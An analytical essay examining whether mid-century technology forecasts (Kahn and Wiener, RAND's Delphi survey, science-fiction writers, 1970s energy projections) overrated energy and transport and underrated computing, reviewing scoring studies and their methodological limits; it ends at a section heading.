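# Why mid-century technology forecasts overrated transport and energy but underrated computation

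## The forecasts, the forecasters and what it means to overrate a technology

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines and techniques people will have at a later date and how widely they will use them. It became a profession in the three decades after the Second World War, mainly in the United States, and many forecasters made predictions for the year 2000. The usual verdict is that they expected too much of energy and transport and too little of the computer. By this account, they predicted that reactors would supply almost unlimited power and families would fly to work, while computers would stay big, expensive and rare. A technology was over-forecast if it arrived later, on a smaller scale or at a higher cost than people predicted, and under-forecast if it arrived sooner, on a larger scale or at a lower cost. Both sides in arguments about artificial intelligence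 (AI) can use this verdict, whether they think experts habitually exaggerate or habitually miss fast growth.

In 1967, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to the study of the future, and his co-author Anthony Wiener listed one hundred innovations that would "almost certainly occur" in the last third of the century. They published the list in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, and again in their book *The Year 2000*, where they called the innovations "very likely". With the same stated confidence, they predicted pervasive business use of computers (number 74) and the use of nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and the generation of power (number 27). Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel rate all hundred, and the panel judged that fewer than half had come true in time. Muehlhauser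 (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, listed the business computer among the four best-rated forecasts and the nuclear explosives among the four worst.

The order of the list is odd in hindsight. Kahn and Wiener first listed the twenty-five items that most readers would accept as progress. They put nuclear explosives and the widespread use of nuclear reactors in the next twenty-five, because many people would want governments to restrain such things. The business computer was among the last fifty, which they included partly for their interest and partly to show that anyone could compile a hundred near-certain innovations "fairly easily".

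### Who made the forecasts, and what they stood to gain

Kahn had made his name at RAND, which a writer in Bookforum describes as the US Air Force's in-house think tank at the time and a steady source of justification for bigger Air Force budgets. In 1961 he co-founded another think tank, the Hudson Institute. According to Jonn's *The war system cannot be allowed to disappear*, the institute was taking on more and more government contracts by 1966. Such think tanks depended on clients who needed reasons to spend. This gave them an incentive to forecast large changes in the near future, whether promising or threatening, since either could sell a study.

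A subtler influence shaped RAND's best-known forecasting exercise, in which some of the forecasters were describing their own plans. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used a Delphi survey, which questions experts in several rounds and shows them the group's answers in between. Of the 82 people who replied, 35 worked at RAND and another 7 were its consultants. The forecasts included a permanent base on the Moon by 1984. Gordon and Helmer attributed the space panel's close agreement about the next fifteen years to the firm timetable that its specialists expected to keep. The report was still not promotional, since Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the predictions were reliable.

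Government agencies had programmes to defend, most obviously the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was in charge of civilian nuclear power in the United States. Energy projections of the early 1950s showed no immediate need for power reactors, according to a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's regulatory work. The urgency came from fear that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would develop nuclear power first, and in 1953 one commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race". The International Atomic Energy Agency later conceded that predictions of nuclear power's spread had come to depend on how hopeful the forecaster was and the year of the forecast.

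Company heads and their engineers had products to sell. In 1965 the magazine *Popular Mechanics* described Autoline, General Motors' proposed system for steering cars electronically along special lanes, almost bumper to bumper, at 50 miles an hour. Wang's *Technological predictions* quotes the description from a collection of the magazine's forecasts, and it is hard to tell how much of it was advertising. Some companies did back their optimism with their own money. Westinghouse and General Electric sold early nuclear plants at fixed prices and absorbed large unexpected costs in building them. Either they believed their own figures or they thought a new market was worth the loss.

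The magazines needed readers, and a dull future sells few copies. Wang's favourite example is the personal helicopter of 1951, a two-seater small enough to land on the lawn, which the magazine presented as simple, practical and foolproof. An editor who printed that faced no penalty when the forecast failed. Science fiction writers such as Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov, who also wrote nonfiction about the future, had similar incentives, because their income depended on interesting an audience and a missed date decades later did them little harm. The sociologist Daniel Bell, who chaired the commission behind *Toward the Year 2000*, complained that speculation about the future had so far been respectable only in science fiction, which lay "outside a sense of responsibility". Yet forecasters also drew on science fiction writers. Kahn and Wiener, for example, thanked G. Harry Stine, a rocket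 engineer who also wrote science fiction, for his suggestions.

The buyers of forecasts mattered as much as the sellers. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Future of Business*, a report from the period, summarizes the market as "A need exists. It is filled." TIME's *The Future*, which covered the *Daedalus* issue, observed that technology-minded forecasters tended to see the future "coming up pretty much roses". But a general incentive to optimism cannot by itself explain the pattern in the 1967 forecasts. Computer makers had as much to gain from rosy forecasts as reactor makers did, yet the usual view is that everyone underrated computers.

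### Whether, when, how much, and what nobody mentioned

Saying that forecasters "overrated" nuclear power conflates several kinds of mistake. A forecast can be wrong about whether something happens, when it happens, or how large or cheap it becomes, and it can easily be right about one of these and wrong about another.

Number 26 on Kahn and Wiener's list, widespread use of nuclear reactors for power, came true. Bodanski (2004) counts 440 reactors operating in 31 countries in November 2003, supplying about a sixth of the world's electricity. Their combined capacity was 360 gigawatts, a gigawatt being roughly the output of one large reactor. In 1972, however, the AEC had forecast between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts by 2000 for the United States alone. World capacity in 2003 was less than half of the lowest figure in that forecast. The field's record on nuclear power therefore looks good if judged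 by whether the technology was adopted, but poor if judged by how much capacity was built.

Forecasts of computing show the same split, but in the opposite direction. Kay, in *The future is not what it used to be*, credits the Hudson Institute with foreseeing much of what computers would do, from automated banking to high-speed data processing. He thinks it missed miniaturisation, and processing so cheap that people would own a computer instead of a terminal to a central machine. This is a little unfair, because the institute's list includes home computers to run the household (number 84) and personal electronic equipment for computing (number 81). Yet number 75 has homes and businesses sharing computers "on a metered basis", as they would buy gas or water, which implies that the forecasters did not expect computing to become nearly free. They foresaw the uses of computers but, at best, only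 part of the fall in price.

Their format helped to hide this. Only two of the hundred items give a price, under $20 for a television set and under a cent a page for photocopies. The others use words such as "inexpensive", "widespread" or "improved", or give no indication of scale or cost. A panel can score such items on whether and when they came true, but hardly on scale or cost, and the usual verdict on computing is mostly about those.

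Errors of timing are the hardest to distinguish from other errors. The respondents to Gordon and Helmer's survey expected automatic translating machines to be helping world communication by 1984. Good ones did arrive, but decades later. The respondents also expected a Moon base by 1984. None exists yet, and whether the forecast was premature or simply wrong depends on how long one is prepared to wait. Without a date, a forecast of this kind can never fail. Albright's panel had a separate grade, "not yet", for such cases.

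Another kind of error is omission, where nobody forecast a technology at all. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged at the outset that a study like theirs "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected". Scoring exercises that begin with a list of forecasts cannot count omissions, because a technology that is not on the list cannot lower the score. Omissions are also hard to establish. Wang concludes from the *Popular Mechanics* collection that people did not see mobile phones, the internet or modern software coming. That may be true of the magazine, but Kahn and Wiener included "two-way pocket phones" in 1967, and Murray Leinster's 1946 short story "A Logic Named Joe" put networked machines that answer questions into ordinary homes. Since somebody had usually thought of the technology, it is more useful to ask whether anyone planners listened to had thought of it and grasped how big it would be.

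### Three different things called computing

"Computing" also needs dividing up. One part is hardware, meaning the machine's speed, size and cost. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, finds that computer performance grew by an average of 55 per cent a year between 1940 and 2001. Over the thirty-three years covered by Kahn and Wiener's forecast, that rate multiplies performance almost two million times. Growth on that scale is very hard to grasp intuitively, and even a forecaster bold enough to predict a thousandfold improvement would have been far too low.

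Forecasters often correctly predicted what people would use computers for, because storing records, checking credit and controlling factories were existing jobs that early computers were visibly starting to do.

Forecasts of machine intelligence could err in the other direction, by being too optimistic. Gordon and Helmer asked their automation panel when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests, printed in English, and score above 150. The median answer in the final round was 1990, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1984 to 2000. No machine could do it in 1990. Their own summary included high-IQ machines in the world of 2000 but left newspapers printed at home by remote facsimile to a sketch of 2100. People were getting newspapers over the internet in the 1990s, long before any computer could have taken the test. The claim that mid-century experts "underrated computers" therefore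 needs to distinguish machine intelligence from other uses of computers.

### Keeping score

The simplest measure of a forecaster is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that came true by their date. It is easy to inflate. Fred Iklé, another contributor to *Toward the Year 2000*, pointed out that one can make any number of trivial or useless predictions that will turn out to be true. A forecaster who tried hard questions and was frank about the odds may have a low hit rate.

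Calibration, which deals with that second case, is the match between a forecaster's stated confidence and hit rate. Of ten claims given a 90 per cent chance, nine should come true. A forecaster who gives each of twenty events a 10 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated if two of them happen, even with a hit rate of one in ten.

Judging calibration requires knowing how confident the forecaster was, and older forecasts seldom give a number. Muehlhauser had to reconstruct one for Kahn and Wiener, whose book lists a hundred innovations. They wrote that responsible opinion could find each one very likely by 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. They then listed twenty-five "less likely" possibilities, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between one to five and five to one correspond to chances between about 17 and 83 per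 cent, so they must have given the main hundred chances above 83 per cent. Only about 45 per cent of those forecasts were right, so they were grossly overconfident. Untrained people answering general knowledge questions do better, as they tend to be right 70 to 80 per cent of the time when they claim 90 per cent confidence. Muehlhauser is fairly sure of his reading of the book but not certain. The book also disclaims any attempt to predict, and many of its items are vague enough for judges to differ over.

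A base rate is the share of earlier forecasts of some kind that came true, and it gives a starting probability for the next forecast of that kind. If twelve of forty came true, a new one starts at 30 per cent, before anybody looks at its particular merits. The forty earlier forecasts are the reference class, and somebody has to use judgement to choose them. On Albright's figures, a forecast starts at a little under one half if it is compared with the whole 1967 list, but at about 80 per cent if it is compared only with the items on computers and communication.

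### The trouble with famous quotations

Much of what people believe about old forecasts comes from lists of experts' mistakes. These lists are poor evidence because their compilers choose predictions that were wrong. If experts made a thousand predictions and got nine hundred right, the hundred errors could still fill a book, and its readers would learn nothing about the other nine hundred. Compilers also pick errors that make a good story, which for nuclear power means extravagant hope and for computers means doubt. Lists chosen this way would make mid-century forecasters seem to have overrated transport and energy and underrated computation, even if the forecasts as a whole showed no such pattern.

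Some entries are also doubtful, like the remark about a world market for five computers that people attribute to Thomas Watson of IBM. Others are genuine but quoted without their context. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the AEC, did speak of electricity "too cheap to meter". Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* explains the phrase as a low fixed monthly charge for as much current as the customer wanted, which is optimistic but is not free power. People also forget the conditions attached to forecasts. Roger Revelle, an oceanographer at the *Daedalus* meetings, recalled a 1935 forecast that the United States would have 165 million people by 1990; it already had 190 million in 1965. The forecaster had said that his figure held only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued, but according to Revelle, everybody accepted the prediction and ignored the condition.

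Lists of successes have the same defect. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) looks back at the 1964 survey and names artificial organs and oral contraceptives among the many predictions that came true, but examples picked afterwards cannot give a hit rate. Luu reviewed the records of well-known futurists and found that poor forecasters often advertise a few hits to sell their next round of predictions. An admirer of the inventor Ray Kurzweil had claimed 86 per cent accuracy for a list of his predictions, but when Luu rescored the same list, the result was 7 per cent.

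To avoid selection bias, Luu chose the sample before looking at the results, taking the names from Wikipedia's list of futurists. All of them turned out to have poor records, so Luu had to add some better forecasters from memory for comparison. Luu acknowledges that this reintroduced the bias.

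## Studies that score old forecasts field by field

Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of a hundred innovations is a good test of the familiar account because anyone who grades the whole list has to count the failures along with the successes. In the best-known grading, Albright found that the forecasters had predicted computing better than any other field, which fits poorly with that account.

### Eight judges and a hundred forecasts

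Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade each forecast independently on a five-point scale. As Muehlhauser describes it, grades of 1 ("Bingo") and 2 ("Okay") went to predictions that had come true, with a 1 for remarkable predictions and a 2 for good ones. A 3 meant that the innovation had not happened yet but still might, a 4 ("Oops") that the forecast was wrong, and a 5 ("What?") that the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 of the hundred forecasts passed, which required an average grade of 2 or lower.

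The pass mark is strict enough that a single judge could fail a forecast. If seven judges chose "Okay" and the eighth chose "Not Yet", the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would fail. It would pass if one of the seven had chosen "Bingo" instead. The scoring therefore favored forecasts that at least one judge found remarkable. This may have helped computing, whose successes were obvious around 2000, though it can hardly explain all of its lead.

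The score seems to depend less on who judges the forecasts than on whether near misses count. Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston who admits to being a lenient marker, judged the same hundred forecasts alone and tried to be strict. He found that 49 per cent had clearly occurred by the turn of the century, close to the panel's figure. Another 25 per cent were near misses, and counting them would have raised his score to 74 per cent.

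Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields: infrastructure and transportation, health and humans, materials, defence, computers and communication, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, and no other field did better than about 50 per cent. The four best-rated forecasts were the business computer, cheap high-capacity communication around the world, satellite broadcasts direct to the home, and a broad forecast about uses of lasers. The four worst were two on human hibernation, one on inexpensive missile defence, and the one on nuclear explosives.

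The reliability of the 80 per cent figure for computing depends on how many computing forecasts there were. An even split across the nine fields would put about eleven in each. If eight out of ten computing forecasts were right, a standard 95 per cent interval for the underlying hit rate would run from 49 to 94 per cent. If sixteen out of twenty were right, it would run from 58 to 92 per cent. In the first case, 37 of the other ninety forecasts were right, or 41 per cent, and in the second, 29 of the other eighty were right, or 36 per cent. On either assumption, computing forecasts were right about twice as often as the rest. That is a wide gap to attribute to luck, but one of the nine fields had to come top, and with only ten computing forecasts, luck could account for a good part of the lead.

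Albright's results only partly test the claim that forecasters overrated transport and energy but underrated computation. Energy is not one of the nine fields, and transport is grouped with infrastructure. The results set computing apart from the other fields, but they do not show that transport forecasts did worse than those for medicine or materials. Judged by this list, Kahn and Wiener expected too much of nearly every field, and energy and transport may just be the best-remembered cases.

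The split by field also changes how confident the forecasters appear. Muehlhauser read them as expecting 90 to 95 hits, but he doubted this because he found it hard to believe that they were so sure of such radical and specific predictions. He thought they might have meant that 90 to 95 of the items had "a great likelihood" of happening, with a chance of 65 to 90 per cent each. Even at 65 per cent, they should have expected around sixty hits, so they would still have been overconfident, though less grossly.

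Yet Kahn and Wiener applied the same words to the whole list, including computers. About 80 per cent of their computing forecasts were right, which is close to what those words implied on any reading, and with so few forecasts the result is also compatible with a rate of 90 per cent. They were therefore fairly well calibrated in computing. Nearly all of their overconfidence was in the other eight fields, where they were about as sure but were right perhaps two times in five.

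### Was this generation unusually bad?

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans of an earlier period with what followed and also found a hit rate below one half, even counting predictions that were still coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the particular subject did not improve it. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

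Wise found that people predicted the effects of a technology significantly less well than they predicted the technology itself. This matters because much of the mid-century record concerns effects. For example, whether most people would fly in a supersonic airliner is largely a question about the technology's effects, separate from whether engineers could build one.

### How RAND turned opinions into dates

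Gordon and Helmer's survey for RAND allows a different test, because the experts gave dates. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each answered four questionnaires about two months apart, with an average of 14.5 replies per panel in each round. In the first round, for example, the science panel named 49 inventions that its members thought both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. In the second, they spread their probabilities for each invention over a series of periods, and the organisers used these to calculate the year by which each expert gave it a 50 per cent chance. In later rounds the organisers reported the group's median, asked those who disagreed for their reasons, and passed the reasons on.

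The dates could change a lot between rounds. For widespread use of drugs to control personality, the median began at 2050, fell to 2000 in the next round and ended at 1983. Gordon and Helmer had made the wording more precise between rounds, and the panel's membership had changed slightly, so it is unclear how much the panelists had changed their minds. The panel agreed more readily on reliable weather forecasts, with a median of 1975 and the middle half of the answers running from 1972 to 1988.

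Each of these median dates marks even odds that the event will have happened by then. If the panel were perfectly calibrated, about half of the events would happen by their median dates and the rest later or never, so 100 per cent is the wrong standard for judging the survey.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a study of old forecasts to learn how far it could rely on long-range ones. The study, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, examined 769 forecasts from sixteen documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could check 435 of them. A forecast that named a single year counted as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length before or after that year. An event predicted in 1964 for 1984, for example, had to happen between 1978 and 1990. By this rule, only 11 of the 61 forecasts checked from Gordon and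 Helmer's report succeeded, or 18 per cent. For Kahn and Wiener's book the figure was 12 out of 32, but this is not a score for the hundred innovations alone, because the forecasts from the book also covered subjects such as population.

Mullins concludes that long-range forecasts as a whole were as likely to put an event too late as too early. This doesn't establish that the mid-century reputation for rashness is undeserved, because the timing figures can include only events that happened. The most extravagant forecasts are the most likely to be left out. For example, the study includes a forecast that flying cars would be commonplace by 2010, which counts as a failure in the hit rate but is left out of the timing figures because there is no arrival date to compare with the prediction.

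After removing extreme cases, Mullins had 58 expert forecasts, nearly all of them from the RAND survey. Only 19 of the events had happened, and those came on average six years earlier than the experts had predicted. So the experts were too hopeful about most of what they forecast and too cautious about much of the rest, which roughly matches the familiar account. Some of the caution may be an artefact, because the researchers found several forecasts of things that seemed to exist already. One predicted a light rocket weapon for infantry for 1984, although the bazooka dated from 1942.

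This study is the only one of the group that gives a separate figure for energy. Ten of 32 energy forecasts succeeded (31 per cent), compared with 47 of 128 technology forecasts (37 per cent). With only 32 energy forecasts, the confidence interval runs from about 18 to 49 per cent, so the difference means little. Economic forecasts did clearly worse, with 17 of 91 succeeding (19 per cent). Mullins treats technology as a single field, which groups computers with spacecraft and weapons. Many of the energy forecasts came from a 1977 report written after the 1973 oil shock. The results do not show that energy forecasters were unusually poor at predicting what would happen and when, though how much they expected is a separate question.

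In the same study, forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time and expert opinion 16 per cent. But the trend forecasts came from three documents and the expert ones almost entirely from one, so the comparison is partly between subjects, such as city populations for the trend forecasts and robot servants for the experts. The results also don't support Mullins's conclusion that every method beat a random guess, which the study estimates would succeed 21 per cent of the time. The test could only show that a method was worse than guessing, so a method that passed was not necessarily better, and the experts' success rate was slightly below the rate for guessing.

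An earlier project by the same firm, for the US Department of Defense, examined about 300 forecasts, all about technology. Mullins described an extended version in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), a forecast's method and time horizon mattered more than most of its other attributes. Long-range forecasts did worse than short-range ones, but the 2018 study found no such difference among its forecasts, which all looked at least ten years ahead. In the journal version, Fye and colleagues (2013) reported that forecasts predicted events too late as often as too early. They also found that forecasts about computing and robotics were more accurate than others, which gives some independent support to Albright's result for computing, though their data did not explain the difference.

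### Novelists, futurists and their graders

Hit rates vary far more between studies of individual forecasters. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a project on Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein that Karnofsky commissioned from Arb, a small research firm. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, a label they earned by entertaining readers rather than by predicting accurately. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, for predictions and ignored their fiction. Contractors graded each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

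The table uses Karnofsky's counts of predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. "Technology" means what a machine would be able to do. The last column covers the remaining predictions, which were about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. Its figures are the totals minus the technology counts.

| Writer | Technology: right / wrong / ambiguous | Share right, ambiguous left out | Share right, ambiguous counted as wrong | Other predictions: share right, ambiguous left out |
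|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 / 4 / 8 | 73% | 48% | 32% |
| Clarke | 85 / 82 / 29 | 51% | 43% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 14 / 20 / 6 | 41% | 35% | 19% |

Arb's own strict rates for technology, 57, 48 and 36 per cent, fall between the two versions. Asimov's lead is fragile because it rests on fifteen clear cases, and his margin over Heinlein shrinks by more than half if the ambiguous ones count against him. The gap between technology and everything else is more interesting, because all three writers predicted what machines would do better than they predicted the consequences, which agrees with what Wise found for an earlier generation.

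The three men's records differ more on difficult predictions than they do overall. Of the predictions graded 4 or 5 for difficulty, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. Some of Heinlein's successes were predictions that something, such as time travel, would not happen. Karnofsky thought many of Clarke's successes amounted to saying that progress would not be too exciting.

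The misses Karnofsky quotes as examples fit the familiar account very well. Asimov expected that by 2014 ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the surface. Clarke imagined huge factories extracting metals from seawater with cheap thermonuclear power. The hits include Clarke's forecast of instant contact with friends anywhere on Earth and Asimov's of telephone screens for reading documents. But Karnofsky picked these examples to give a flavour of the predictions, and another of Asimov's misses, a revolving transparent cube for watching ballet in three dimensions, involves neither transport nor energy. Arb did not publish separate rates for transport, energy and computing, which could settle the matter.

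Luu's grades for professional futurists are much lower. Besides the 7 per cent for Kurzweil, they include 3 per cent for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10 per cent for Patrick Dixon. Several others, including Alvin Toffler, made predictions that were mostly too vague to score.

Part of the gap comes from who the forecasters were. Karnofsky and Luu did not choose the novelists and futurists for their accuracy, but professional futurists have to keep up a reputation for boldness, which a novelist asked for an essay on the year 2014 does not depend on. Luu also blames a habit of applying one big idea to every subject, as Kurzweil applied accelerating growth to life expectancy as well as to computers. By contrast, the economist Bryan Caplan, one of the forecasters Luu added because they already had decent records, scores 100 per cent, largely because he makes very conservative predictions and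 takes the other side of other people's bad bets. That takes skill, but it would not have produced a list like Kahn and Wiener's.

The rest of the gap comes from differences in the grading rules. Kurzweil's predictions are the clearest case because several people have graded them. Karnofsky cites a 2013 assessment of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009, which found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. A follow-up on his predictions for 2019 found that false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Those results lie between Luu's 7 per cent and the 86 per cent that Kurzweil's admirer claimed, though the lists of predictions also differed.

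A forecast's score depends heavily on how the grader treats predictions with several parts. Suppose a prediction makes five independent claims, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right. On average, a grader who scores each claim separately will report 80 per cent, one who requires all five to be right will report 33 per cent, and one who gives credit when most are right will report about 94 per cent. Many of Kahn and Wiener's items have several parts. In number 71, one of the best rated, they predict communication that is inexpensive, high in capacity, worldwide, regional and local, for homes as well as businesses.

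Even with an agreed rule, readers differ about what a text predicts. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used language models to repeat part of Arb's work on a single newspaper article by Asimov. One model found between 6 and 17 predictions, depending on the run. A more consistent model found 15, while Arb had found 14. Spicer could match ten of the model's predictions to Arb's, and seven of those ten received the same grade. The model tended to grade more harshly than Arb, and Spicer had made some adjustments to its instructions to bring the grades closer, so the agreement makes both sets of grades look more reliable than they are.

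### Why Muehlhauser drew so little from them

Muehlhauser hoped to learn from such studies how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more, but in a later survey for Open Philanthropy he reported that he had learned little of value. The most common problem was that the forecasts were vague. Gordon and Helmer's panel, for example, expected reliable weather forecasts by about 1975 but did not say how often a forecast had to be right to count as reliable. Precise forecasts could also be hard to check. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources Mullins's team found to check it against differed substantially, and one of them counted from age 15.

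Even a clean hit rate is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Nobody in 1967 polled educated people on Kahn and Wiener's hundred items, so no one can say how many an ordinary reader would have got right. Companies were already buying computers, so the business computer may have been easy to predict. In his studies of political experts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave each question a fixed set of answers, so he knew how often a random choice would be correct. The old technology forecasts did not have fixed sets of answers. Open Philanthropy's survey lists Kott and Perconti (2018) among the few systematic evaluations and finds that all of them share many of these faults. Karnofsky gives overall accuracy rates of 76 and 37 per cent for two papers in that survey, but says the rates are difficult to interpret without a sense of how hard the predictions were.

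Incentives were also weak. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the people behind the most famous forecasting exercises nor their funders ever went back to check the forecasts. In his survey for Open Philanthropy, he also advises against drawing major conclusions from the study that his own organisation paid for. That study treats every forecast as a claim that something will first happen in about a certain year, which leads to some odd verdicts.

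Karnofsky is more positive about the same evidence. He sees hit rates of 40 to 50 per cent on interesting predictions as a recurring result. He agrees that past forecasters were overconfident but does not conclude, as critics tend to, that they were unable to say anything worthwhile. The results by field support him for computing, if the high hit rate there can be taken at face value.

### How a field can score well and still be underrated

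Most items on these lists say that something will become possible, common or cheap. Such a forecast is wrong if too little happens, but not if more happens than the forecaster expected. "Pervasive business use of computers", for example, would be correct whether every large company had one computer or every desk did. Yes-or-no scoring therefore counts against forecasters who expected too much, but almost never against those who expected too little.

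The effect can be strong enough to give a perfect score to the forecast with the larger error. Suppose a forecaster in 1967 lists ten milestones for each of two technologies to reach by 2000, with performance 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times better. The first technology improves almost two million times, as computers would at the average rate that Nordhaus measured. All ten milestones come true, so the forecaster scores 100 per cent, although the top figure was too low by a factor of nearly two thousand. The second technology improves tenfold. Only three milestones come true, so the forecaster scores 30 per cent, although the top figure was too high by a factor of only about one hundred.

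On this reasoning, an 80 per cent hit rate in computing is about what one would expect if Kahn and Wiener had underrated the field, because progress faster than they imagined would have made nearly all of their forecasts come true in time. One would expect the same rate if they had understood the field well, which is closer to Albright's own view that sustained trends already visible in 1967 made it predictable. The score alone does not show which explanation is right.

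Gordon and Helmer's automation panel did put a number on one forecast about computers, a tenfold increase in the capital invested in those that control industrial processes, but a thousandfold increase would have satisfied it too. The survey also forecast a central data store "with wide access" for retrieving information, which had a less stable meaning than the weather forecasts. Muehlhauser points out in his survey for Open Philanthropy that it came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions. A grader who counts thousands as wide access will record a success and miss how far the panel's idea of "wide" may have been from what happened.

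Omissions are even harder to see in a score. The automation panel's 25 developments include computers that direct air traffic, check credit, look up the law, collect taxes and interpret medical symptoms, along with household robots and automated highways. None of the developments, as Gordon and Helmer list them, is a small, cheap or personally owned computer. None of the scoring rules penalizes the panel for this omission.

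A timing rule like Mullins's penalises some forecasts for excessive caution, since an event that comes much earlier than predicted counts as a miss. But it still treats a technology as something that arrives on a certain date. Only forecasts that include a figure can show whether they overestimated or underestimated a quantity or price. One of the well-stated examples in the survey for Open Philanthropy is a 1967 forecast that installed power in the European Economic Community, evidently nuclear power, would grow a hundredfold, from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000.

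## Energy forecasts compared with what was built and used

Energy forecasters usually gave figures as well as dates, so their errors can be measured. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared forecasts of American energy use in 2000 with the actual figure, 103 exajoules (about 98 quads, the unit American forecasters mostly used). Actual use was at the very bottom of the range in a government review of several dozen forecasts from the 1970s. An exajoule is a billion billion joules. The figures are for primary energy, which includes all the fuel burned in a power station and not only the electricity it produces.

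The table shows four of the forecasts that Craig and colleagues discuss. They came from Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington; Dupree and West at the Department of the Interior, with a later revision by Dupree; and the economists Hudson and Jorgenson.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Energy use in 2000 (exajoules) | Excess over the actual 103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future (middle projection) | 1963 | 141 | 37% |
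| Dupree and West | 1972 | 201 | 95% |
| Dupree, revised | 1975 | 172 | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | 63% |

In the last official forecast before the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Dupree and West predicted that the United States would use 201 exajoules of energy in 2000, but it used 103. The country had used about 70 exajoules in 1970, according to official statistics reproduced in The Physics Factbook's *Power Consumption of the United States*. The forecast was an ordinary extrapolation, since reaching 201 required growth of 3.6 per cent a year, close to the rate of the previous two decades. Actual growth averaged only 1.3 per cent. Over thirty years, that difference of 2.3 percentage points nearly doubles the total. Dupree and West expected annual use to rise by 131 exajoules, about four times the actual increase of 33.

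*Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (Lane, 1977) collected forecasts that assumed growth would continue at its historical rate. Their average for 2000 was almost identical to Dupree and West's figure.

### Lines that could and could not continue

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who founded the Electric Power Research Institute, plotted energy use against gross national product and found that the points had stayed close to a straight line for decades. He then extended the line and assumed that the economy would keep growing at its post-war rate. Both extrapolations went wrong, because economic growth slowed and, after 1973, Americans began to produce more with each unit of energy.

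Starr also extrapolated the share of primary energy used to generate electricity. It had been growing by 2.6 per cent a year, and on that trend it would reach about 50 per cent in 2000. The actual share was 33 per cent. The trend had to break eventually, because a share cannot pass 100 per cent, and at 2.6 per cent a year it would have reached that limit by 2027. The ceiling was a good reason to expect slower growth, although it does not explain why the trend broke as early as it did. Craig and colleagues note that Starr did not consider where the limit might come.

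The California Energy Commission did consider limits to demand, and it correctly predicted that growth in electricity use would slow. A central part of its case was that nearly every household in the Sacramento valley had air conditioning by the late 1970s, so few were left to buy it. The argument could still have failed if people had built much bigger houses or kept them much cooler.

### What the oil shock explains

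The embargo explains only part of the overestimate. Forecasters who already knew about it still expected far too much, and Dupree's 1975 revision removed less than a third of the original error. No forecaster could have dated the embargo in advance, though a group under Pierre Wack at the oil company Shell had considered the growing power of a few oil-producing countries, and this helped the company respond when the embargo came.

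Hudson and Jorgenson's 1979 forecast is more revealing because its price assumptions were roughly right. They assumed that in 2000 oil would cost about $25 a barrel and electricity about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, in 2000 dollars, yet they overestimated energy consumption by 63 per cent. Craig and colleagues cite work by Sanstad, Koomey and Laitner, who found that such models gave the right consumption only if they assumed prices several times higher than the real ones. Sanstad and his co-authors attributed this to the models' inability to represent technology that improves in response to economic conditions. Making models more complex did not solve the problem. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar at an international research institute, almost exactly reproduced the results of its multimillion-dollar energy study with a hand calculator and some of the study's own assumptions.

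By the end of the 1970s, some forecasts were much more accurate. *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years* (Joskow 2003) reviews two 1979 studies that forecast energy use in 2000 at about 120 and 127 exajoules. Those totals were only 15 to 20 per cent too high, but the growth they forecast from 1976 was 60 to 80 per cent too high. The economy grew about as fast as both studies had assumed, so a weak economy does not explain the error.

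The errors differed by sector. One team, from Resources for the Future, expected industry to use 50 exajoules of energy, but it used 34. The team had assumed that manufacturing would grow faster than the rest of the economy. Manufacturing's share of the economy instead fell from 22.5 to 15.8 per cent. The team underestimated energy use only in transport, mainly because Americans drove much more than it had assumed. This underestimate of ordinary driving fits poorly with the familiar account that forecasters overrated transport.

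### Forecasts that were right, and why

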